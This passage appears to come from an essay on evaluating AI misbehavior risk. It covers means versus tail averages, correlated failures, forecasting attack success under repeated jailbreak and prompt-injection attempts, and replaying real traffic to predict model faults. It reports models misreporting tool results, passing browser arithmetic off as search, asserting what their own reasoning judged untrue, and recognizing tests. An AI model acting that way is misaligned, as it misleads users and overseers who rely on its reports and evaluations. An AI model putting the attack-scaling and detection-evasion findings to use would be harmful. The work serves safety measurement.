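A widely used model will sooner or later be used in its worst contexts, but it doesn't follow that the tail is the right thing to measure.

Suppose people use a model n times and each context is an independent draw from its traffic. In a given context x, the chance of avoiding misbehavior is 1 − p(x). Averaged over all the contexts that might come up, this is 1 − M, where M is the traffic-weighted mean. Since the uses are independent, the chance of avoiding misbehavior every time is (1 − M)ⁿ, and so

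Pr[at least one failure in n uses] = 1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

This formula depends only on the mean, so two models with the same mean have the same chance of at least one failure, whether their misbehavior is spread evenly across contexts or concentrated in a few.

C always commits its irreversible act in 1 context in 10 million, so the act's mean probability is 10⁻⁷. The chance that it happens at least once is about 9.5% in a million uses, 63% in 10 million, and above 99.99% in 100 million. A model with a 1 in 10 million chance of committing the act in each context would have the same figures.

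Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, also apply the formula to the steps of a single task performed by an AI agent, where each step carries some chance of a harmful action. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, a task of 1,000 steps has about a 1% chance of including one. This is only a first approximation, because the steps of a real task depend on one another.

Angell and colleagues conclude that evaluations must account for rare failures across both inputs and outputs. For predicting whether a failure will occur, that advice is right to the extent that rare failures contribute to the mean and a small test will miss them. Replacing the mean with a tail average requires a further reason, either that the estimate of the mean is poor, that failures happen together, or that people care about ruin in a way that expected harm doesn't capture.

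### When the estimate of the mean is poor

To know C's mean, the developer has to know that dangerous contexts make up 1 in 10 million of its traffic. A sample is unlikely to contain enough of them to estimate that rate, so the developer has to infer it by an argument that could be wrong. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, offers one way to extrapolate from smaller samples, but it also relies on assumptions.

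Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters for very small probabilities. An expert's calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe only if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and S means that the argument is sound, then

Pr(X) = Pr(X | S) · Pr(S) + Pr(X | not S) · Pr(not S)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

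A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top journals, and some flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a finding that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

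Model C's figure has the same weakness. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the developer has misunderstood the trigger and that the dangerous contexts make up 1 in 1,000 of the traffic. The best estimate of their share then rises from 1 in 10 million to about 11 in 10 million. This correction gives these contexts eleven times as much weight, as a tail average with k = 11 would.

This gives a practical reason for using a tail average, though it doesn't refute the case for using expected harm, because the corrected figure is still an expected value. An evaluator often suspects that some of the traffic estimates are wrong but doesn't know which ones, and using the tail average amounts to assuming that the errors fall where they do the most damage. It can't protect against a context that the evaluator has left out, because that context's estimated traffic is zero, and multiplying zero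 by k still gives zero.

### When failures happen together

The formula for at least one failure assumes that the uses are independent. But a developer may run thousands of copies of the same model, and whatever makes one copy fail may make them all fail. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single prompt or unusual case can trigger failures in every agent in a system when they all use the same model.

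Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of C, each making 10 million decisions. Together they commit the irreversible act 1,000 times on average. If the copies meet the dangerous contexts independently, the total will be close to 1,000, and the acts will happen one at a time. If a shared event such as a date triggers all the copies at once, there is a 37% chance that nothing happens and a 63% chance that all 1,000 copies commit the act simultaneously at least once.

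Whether independent failures or a shared trigger is worse depends on the harm. If a single act is enough to destroy everything, a shared trigger is better because it leaves a 37% chance that no such act occurs. It is far worse if people could survive isolated failures but not a thousand at once. A shared trigger also defeats the safeguard of having one copy check another's work. The chance that both the worker and the checker fail on a given decision would be 1 in 100 trillion if they failed independently, but it is still 1 in 10 million if the same context sets off both.

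Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, analyze the average harm per agent in a large fleet. Let m be the average harm from independent failures. A shared shock, which adds harm H to each agent, occurs with probability r. As the fleet grows, the mean and the tail average over the worst 1/k of outcomes approach

mean = m + rH
tail average = m + krH

provided that the shock is no more common than 1 in k. With no shared shock, the tail average falls to the mean, because good and bad luck cancel out across many agents. With one, the gap remains however many agents there are. If m = 1, H = 100 and r = 1 in 1,000, the mean is 1.1 and the average over the worst 1% of outcomes is 11. These numbers are only an illustration. Nagaraj and Lee likewise describe their own parameters as illustrative and leave it to later work to estimate them from real deployments.

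They also show that agents can fail together without a shared flaw. If agents respond to one another's behavior, and do so more under stress, small independent errors reinforce each other in bad times but not in good ones, so the whole fleet does worse at once.

Switching to several different models may help less than it seems to. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in 64 market scenarios. It removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left. The remaining behavior was correlated across models, so the variance of the group average could not fall below 0.010, about half the variance of a single model, however large the group. If the remaining behavior had been independent, it would have averaged out in a large group. The correlation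 was higher among more capable models, but the evidence for this trend is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest, because the pairs came from only seven models.

The team also simulated markets in which AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them brought prices closer to the true value. When they all read the same false commentary, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same happens outside trading. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance.

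Correlation is a good reason to examine the tail of the total harm across all copies. A list of p(x) values isn't enough to calculate that tail, because the list doesn't record which contexts arrive together.

### Aversion to ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) distinguish harm from ruin in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. A gambler can win back a partial loss but can't keep playing after losing everything. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for local, recoverable harm but fails for global ruin.

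Part of their argument is about repetition. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may seem acceptable once, but over 10,000 such gambles the chance of ruin is 63%. This calculation uses the earlier formula for at least one failure, so it requires only the mean. It is a reason to count all the gambles, including those that other developers will take later.

Taleb and colleagues also claim that ruin is an infinite harm because the loss lasts forever. If so, no finite benefit can justify any nonzero chance of it. But infinite harms make it impossible to compare risks. A model with a one in a billion chance of causing ruin would have the same expected harm as one with a 10% chance, so a developer would gain nothing by replacing the second with the first. Taleb and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by treating certain risks as practically zero, but somebody still has to decide how small a risk must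 be to count as zero.

Another worry is called "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone could block almost any project by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this does not apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. The reply can also apply to a risk that looks tiny for each use. If people use Model C 10 million times a day, a one in 10 million risk per use gives a 63% chance of at least one occurrence every day.

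A person can be averse to ruin without treating it as infinitely bad. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Suppose one policy causes one unit of harm for certain, and another has a one in a million chance of causing a million units. Both have an expected harm of one unit, but the average harm over the worst 1% of outcomes is 1 unit for the first policy and 100 for the second. Buchak's theory allows someone to prefer the first policy because its worst outcomes are less bad.

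But her theory doesn't support a pure tail average. Under her theory, every possible outcome must have some positive weight, so that improving any of them counts for something, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. A tail average ignores everything outside the tail. If B's developers halved its error rate in ordinary contexts, its average over the worst 1 in 100,000 contexts would still be 0.5. Combining the tail average with the mean fixes this. Easwaran goes further and allows infinite weight on the worst outcome, which then takes priority over all the others, though improving the others can still make a difference.

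Buchak and Easwaran apply their weights to outcomes. Someone who wants to protect humanity from ruin should therefore look at the tail of total harm. The tail of p(x) matters for this purpose only where it helps to estimate the tail of total harm.

### Choosing the size of the tail

Someone who accepts a tail average over contexts still has to choose k, and that choice can determine which model ranks worst. Model A has the highest tail average when k is below about 198, B when k is between about 198 and 5 million, and C when k is above 5 million. *SHARP* (2026), a benchmark for social harms, uses the worst 5% of prompts, or k = 20. At that level A ranks worst, as it does on the mean.

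There is no agreed way to choose the level. Liu and colleagues think a universal level is unlikely, because applications and users differ in how much caution they need. They train a single model whose caution users can adjust. The dual form suggests a more principled method, which is to estimate how much more common a dangerous context could become. If someone posting a jailbreak online could make B's crafted contexts 1,000 times more common, then k should be at least 1,000. At k = 1,000, B's tail average is five times A's. But this method requires forecasting how far the jailbreak would spread.

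Older industries set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Both rules define a severe event and limit its average rate, so they resemble a severity-weighted mean more than a tail of p(x).

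In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no AI company that appeared to have clear limits of this kind. The thresholds companies had set concerned what a model can do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI systems don't fully match established risk management and may even undermine it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set limits on risk, because setting them means deciding how much harm to accept in return for the benefits and how to treat uncertainty about both.

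## Attack experiments: how often a persistent attacker succeeds

Researchers usually test for misuse by trying an attack once on each harmful request in a benchmark and reporting the share that succeed. This average describes an attacker who tries only once. Real attackers can try again after a failure, and for many purposes they need only one success.

Repetition can help one attack much more than another with the same average success rate. Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 1% over 100 requests. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working on any request, an attacker who tries every request 100 times will succeed on about 63 of them. If the attack always works on one request and never works on the other 99, the same attacker will succeed on only one.

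### From one attempt to many

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use one measure for a single attempt and another for many. Let θᵢ be the chance that one attempt on request i gets a harmful answer. Then

ASR@1 = average of θᵢ over all requests

ASR@N = average of 1 − (1 − θᵢ)ᴺ over all requests

ASR stands for attack success rate, and ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. An attack may change the wording each time, so the chance θᵢ is the average of p(x) over all the contexts that the attack produces for one request. The formula treats attempts as independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure.

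Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show why the average over requests matters. They come from tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, the success rate would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The much lower rate observed at 100 attempts suggests that some targets were much harder than others.

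### Forecasting thousands of attempts

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive. Feng and colleagues therefore developed SABER, a method for forecasting ASR@N from a smaller number of attempts. It assumes that the success chances of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The density at θ is proportional to

θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1)

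The parameter α controls how many requests have a success chance close to 0, and β controls how many have a chance close to 1. A small α means that many requests are very hard to break.

After N attempts, the requests that still hold out are mostly those with a success chance below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with a chance that low is roughly proportional to (1/N)^α. This gives the scaling law

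1 − ASR@N ≈ c · N^(−α)

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. If α is 1, making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of requests that hold out to a tenth. If α is 0.4, about 40% of that share remains, and if α is 0.15, about 71%. A larger α therefore means that persistence pays off faster. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.)

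To estimate α, they make n attempts on each request, count the successes, and choose the values of α and β that make those counts most probable. This allows for luck in small samples. A request with no successes in 100 attempts might be impossible to break, or it might have a 1 in 500 chance of success on each attempt, which would give an attacker an 86% chance of breaking it within 1,000 attempts.

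The most accurate version of the forecast in most tests starts from the success rate already observed at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack has broken 30% of requests after 100 attempts each, and α is 0.4. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share, 70%, by (1/100)^0.4, or about 0.158, which leaves 11%. The forecast for ASR@10,000 is therefore about 89%. This forecast depends heavily on α, and would be 72% with α = 0.2 and 98% with α = 0.8.

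Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They used all 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. For each combination they collected 10,000 attempts per request, so they knew the true success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER then forecast that rate from only 100 attempts per request. Across the 12 combinations, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as exact. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, which doesn't match this average.

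The largest error was about six points, which is small for a tenfold extrapolation. But nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, so an evaluator who relies on them will tend to underestimate the danger. The test also doesn't cover extrapolations as long as the one above, from 100 to 10,000.

The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, Feng and colleagues found borderline results or too many requests on which attacks almost never or almost always succeeded. Some requests may also be unbreakable, for instance because a filter blocks every answer. If 30% of all requests in the example above are unbreakable and α is still 0.4 for the rest, the forecast for 10,000 attempts falls from 89% to 64%. With only 100 attempts per request, it is hard to tell whether the set includes unbreakable requests.

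### The best attack depends on the number of attempts

The ranking of two attack methods reversed as the number of attempts grew. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than Augmentation on one attempt, but Augmentation was ahead by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, Augmentation had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

The fitted values of α explain the reversal. ADV-LLM had an α of 0.16, so extra attempts helped it little, while Augmentation had an α of 0.37. A third method, Jailbreak-R1, had an α of 0.99 and broke 99.97% of the requests within 1,000 attempts. The fitted curves imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM, 20% for Jailbreak-R1 and 15% for Augmentation. An evaluator who tested only ADV-LLM because it had the best single-attempt rate would have concluded that 1,000 attempts break three quarters of the requests, when Jailbreak-R1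 broke nearly all of them.

For this reason, the ASR@N of one method is only a lower bound on the reachable worst case.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) use a much stricter count, in which a jailbreak succeeds only if all k evaluations of it find a harmful response. If each evaluation has an independent chance p of finding one, the jailbreak succeeds with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.5 and ten evaluations, that is about 0.1%, while the chance that at least one evaluation finds a harmful response is about 99.9%.

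The researchers tested four attacks on five open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when an automated judge had to rule a jailbreak successful ten times instead of once. The decline disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from the judge, so it reflects the judge's inconsistency rather than the unreliability of jailbreaks. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the researchers describe the evaluation set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

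They also applied the strict count while searching for jailbreaks, sending each candidate to the target model several times and keeping it only if every response was harmful. Jailbreaks kept after ten such trials scored 12 to 30 points higher in the later ten-check test than those kept after one.

The right count depends on the attacker. The any-success count suits someone who wants one particular request answered and can keep trying in private. The every-success count suits someone who needs a jailbreak to work reliably, perhaps to sell it or build it into an automated service. For most serious misuse the any-success count is the better guide, because a would-be poisoner who has the instructions doesn't need the model to repeat them. But the poisoner also has to recognize which answer is correct, and neither count measures whether they can.

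A person who would be satisfied with any harmful answer has an easier task than someone with a fixed goal, whose one request may be hard. By Feng and colleagues' formulas, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, ten attempts have a 61% chance of at least one success if each is on a randomly chosen request, but only a 41% chance if all ten are on the same randomly chosen request.

The single-attempt rate is still useful when an attacker sends the same hidden instructions to many people and doesn't need to succeed against any particular one. If an injected email succeeds against one agent in 1,000, sending it to a million similar agents will compromise about 1,000 of them.

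Judge errors affect the two counts in opposite directions. If a judge wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 refusals as harmful, and these errors are independent, a model that always refuses will appear to have an ASR@1,000 of 63%. The every-success count removes nearly all such false alarms, but it also discards real jailbreaks that work only occasionally. Even without random errors, judges can disagree about what counts as harmful. After 1,000 attempts with Augmentation on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 97.6% according to one of Feng and colleagues' two judges and 88.0% according to the other.

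### Results for recent models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives attackers' success rates after several different numbers of attempts. One test uses prompt injections from Gray Swan's public competitions. In the first large competition, attackers made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded against every model. For the test, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked on several models, covering 37 scenarios such as stealing private data or making unintended payments.

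| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best result for another company's model at 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

These figures depend on which attacks are used. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts, using 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios. The September figure for the same model was more than twice as high. Anthropic also changed the test setup so that its safety filters could pass some requests to an older model, but most of the increase probably came from the new attacks and scenarios. The benchmark also leaves out attacks tailored to a particular model. Anthropic notes that models do worse if they were targets in the competition that supplied the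 attacks, and it excludes those models from the comparison.

Another set of tests uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trains Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios that it later attacks, and gives it 200 attempts at each. The September card includes results for two versions of Shade, the second with longer and more varied training. It also includes results when Anthropic adds probes that inspect what an agent reads before the agent acts on it.

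| Model and attacker | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, earlier Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with probes, stronger Shade | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5, earlier Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with probes, stronger Shade | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

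(The Opus 5 figures are for the model with its reasoning mode switched on.)

The probes cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 by four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The probes therefore greatly improve safety against an attacker who sends one email to many people, but don't improve it against one who can make 200 attempts at a single target.

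The stronger attacker also reversed the ranking of the two models. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier Shade and much less safe against the later one. This is partly because Anthropic's filters often pass requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without probes, all the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. But customers use the whole product, so the attack success rate against the whole product is the one that matters for safety.

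When attacks rarely succeed, the share of scenarios with at least one success can be more worrying than the share of attempts that succeed. In tests where the agent controls a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (0.07%), but they were in two different scenarios out of 14. Five attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in one scenario. Anthropic considers the difference between the two models to be within chance variation.

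### What an attacker can reach

Anthropic describes the Shade tests as deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup, can't practice on it and risks detection with each attempt. Whether an attacker can reach the worst case depends on such limits.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of two current products, explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations must apply to use Mythos. An attacker who steals a Mythos customer's password may be able to get answers that Fable's safeguards block.

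Whether the attacker is an outsider or the user also matters. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, where the attacker is an outsider. In tests where the user asked an agent for something malicious, it refused at the lowest rate of the models compared. A single worst-case figure would hide this difference.

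Cost does little to limit the number of attempts. At Fable 5.2's list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, an attempt with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs under three cents, and ten thousand attempts cost about $280.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. The testers never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they obtained one with the help of a less capable model. This is good evidence about attackers with similar skill and time, but weaker evidence about better ones. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, similarly argues that 6,000 failed attempts in another set of tests don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. He still advises against deploying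 a system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

The skill required can also fall suddenly, because once somebody publishes a jailbreak, people who could not have discovered it can copy it. Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak partly by how easily an attacker could find it, along with how much it helps the attacker, how many tasks it works on and how much effort it takes to use.

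Monitoring and bans limit attempts more effectively than price does. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of success, and after each failure the provider has a chance d of noticing and banning the account. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / (p + d − pd)

If p is 1 in 1,000 and the provider notices 1% of failures, the attacker has about a 9% chance of ever succeeding with that account. If the provider notices 10% of failures, the chance falls to about 1%. Without bans, it would approach 100%. An attacker who can open 20 accounts has about an 85% chance of succeeding when the provider notices 1% of failures. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer faces no bans.

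### When enough attempts always succeed

A critic of the matching thesis could object that judging misuse by the worst case makes every model fail, so the measure can't help anyone choose between models. If each attempt has even a tiny chance of success, ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. The invented Model C misbehaves only once in a million responses in the contexts an attacker can use, yet an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within a million attempts.

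A claim about how often attackers succeed should include the number of attempts. "Attackers using these 1,804 injections succeed 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts" is a definite statement, and the corresponding figure for Opus 5 is 4.8%. Feng and colleagues also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of the requests. In the three cases they report, the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223 attempts per request, and forecasts from 200 attempts gave about 466, 382 and 197. A developer can compare such numbers with how many attempts attackers are able to make, or use them to measure how many extra attempts a new safeguard forces on an attacker.

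I think this reply is right, but the claim has to specify the attacker's skill and access as well as the number of attempts. Both versions of Shade had 200 attempts per scenario, yet one succeeded in 27 of the Opus 5 scenarios and the other in 40. And if developers choose the number of attempts themselves, they will be tempted to stop where the result still looks good.

For catastrophic misuse, a limit on each person's attempts can also be misleading, because attackers can share what they find. If 1,000 people each make ten attempts at the same dangerous request and one of them posts the answer online, the relevant number of attempts is closer to 10,000 than to ten.

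## Measurements on real traffic: how often ordinary use goes wrong

Most people who use a model aren't attacking it. They want help with an email or a spreadsheet, and the usual failures are small: the model invents a figure, or reports finishing a task that it skipped. Because such failures are minor and correctable, what matters is the total:

total harm = number of responses × M × average harm per failure

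Here M is the traffic-weighted mean. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 invented or misreported the results of its tools in about 207 of every 100,000 responses. If a service produced 100 million responses a day, about 207,000 of them would contain false reports. At the rate of an earlier model, GPT-5.2, which was 65 per 100,000, there would be about 142,000 fewer. A worst-case measure might not change at all, because the model could still misreport its results almost every time in some context.

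### Why difficult prompts give the wrong average

OpenAI has long tested its models on Challenging Prompts, real conversations chosen because earlier models responded badly to them. These prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but this selection weights them differently from their true shares of traffic, w(x). The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model failed on 17.8% of the challenging harassment prompts, but estimates that it would produce harassment in 0.056% of ordinary conversation turns, about 320 times less often.

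That ratio varies widely between behaviors, so an evaluator can't estimate how often each one occurs in real use by dividing its rate on difficult prompts by 320. On difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed graphic violence more often than disallowed sexual content, 16.9% of the time against 6.7%. In real use, sexual content was about eight times as common as violence, at 110 responses per 100,000 against 14.

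Difficult prompts also reflect the failures of older models. Four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, produced no extremist content on the difficult prompts for that category, but in real use the rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Developers also can't write difficult prompts for a kind of misbehavior that nobody has noticed yet.

### Replaying real conversations

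Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed an alternative called *deployment simulation*. The new model writes the next reply at randomly chosen points in past conversations. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and a grader model checks them for known kinds. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of that fault's rate in real use. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the measured rates with the forecasts.

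A context that makes up 1% of the eligible traffic will make up about 1% of a random sample, so the share of bad replies in the sample estimates M. This doesn't require knowing w(x) or p(x) for any particular context.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were split equally among GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories, 11 of which covered disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background.

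The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but it publicly registered those for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 without knowing the results, but not entirely before its release. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the figures it compared the forecasts against.

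### How good the forecasts were

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict which faults would become more or less common from one model to the next. They focused on faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Thirteen such cases, across three releases, also had scores on difficult prompts. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the scores on difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

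Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were in extremism, where no model had failed and the scores couldn't change. Without that category, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. The simulation still does better, but ten cases are too few to tell by how much. A more practical advantage is that the simulation also works for categories that had no difficult prompts, and its accuracy with those included was 84%.

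Forecasting the actual rate is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in responses per 100,000:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treated as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
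| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

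The correlation overstates how well the simulation forecasts. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will put them in roughly the right order. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change since GPT-5.2.

The simulation also did not clearly outperform that simple assumption in the study's formal test. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so a result at least this favorable to the simulation would be common even if it had no advantage. The scoring rule gives the most weight to common faults. The simulation gained a lot by correctly predicting that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tool results much more often, but lost about as much by predicting far too few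 fabricated facts.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so a developer can't use the simulation for those categories and the old rate for the rest.

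Unfortunately, the forecasts were also too low for eight of the 11 content categories. Comparing a simulation of the old model with one of the new removes some of this bias, because an error that affects both partly cancels out. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, also well below the real figure, so the forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 implied almost no change. The real rate rose by about a tenth.

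### Why one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21

The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in its browser tool and passes it off as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. The rate had tripled since GPT-5.2, while the forecast implied that the problem had almost disappeared.

To find out why, the researchers separated two possible sources of error. People might have used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2, making the old conversations unrepresentative, or the simulation might not have reproduced the conditions in which the model really runs. To test the second possibility, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the conversations and the model now matched real use, any remaining gap, apart from chance, had to come from the simulation.

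Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service's, and they have since changed this. Tool misuse may be especially sensitive to such differences.

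The method had more success with the same behavior in GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. When the researchers simulated that release after the fact, their audit found calculator hacking in the replies, even though the older model's conversations contained none. They knew of no other new kind of misalignment from that period, so this is a single success involving a fairly common fault.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. In July 2026, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations using GPT-5.5 itself, and the median error was a factor of 1.2. This figure measures only how faithful the simulation was, since it leaves out any change in how people use a new model. OpenAI also said it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. Much of the method's appeal is that others can hold a developer to its forecasts, which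 requires comparable measurements before and after release.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its measured average rate of misbehavior will be too low. OpenAI reports that recognizing tests has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognize as tests, because real people wrote them for their own purposes.

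Williams and colleagues checked this by showing complete conversations to GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, including coding benchmarks, competition mathematics and tests of scheming, the figure was between 99% and 100%. The model seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

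The researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before responding. They found mentions of being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of the scheming tests. A reply in an online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors trigger some of these mentions and explain why the rate was lower in simulation than in real use.

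The similar percentages show that simulated conversations look no more like tests than real ones do, though a model might still be able to tell the two apart. The researchers tried a harder comparison with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast, so a second model simulated the tools' responses. A judge saw a real ending and a simulated ending for the same task and tried to pick the real one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model could consult the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

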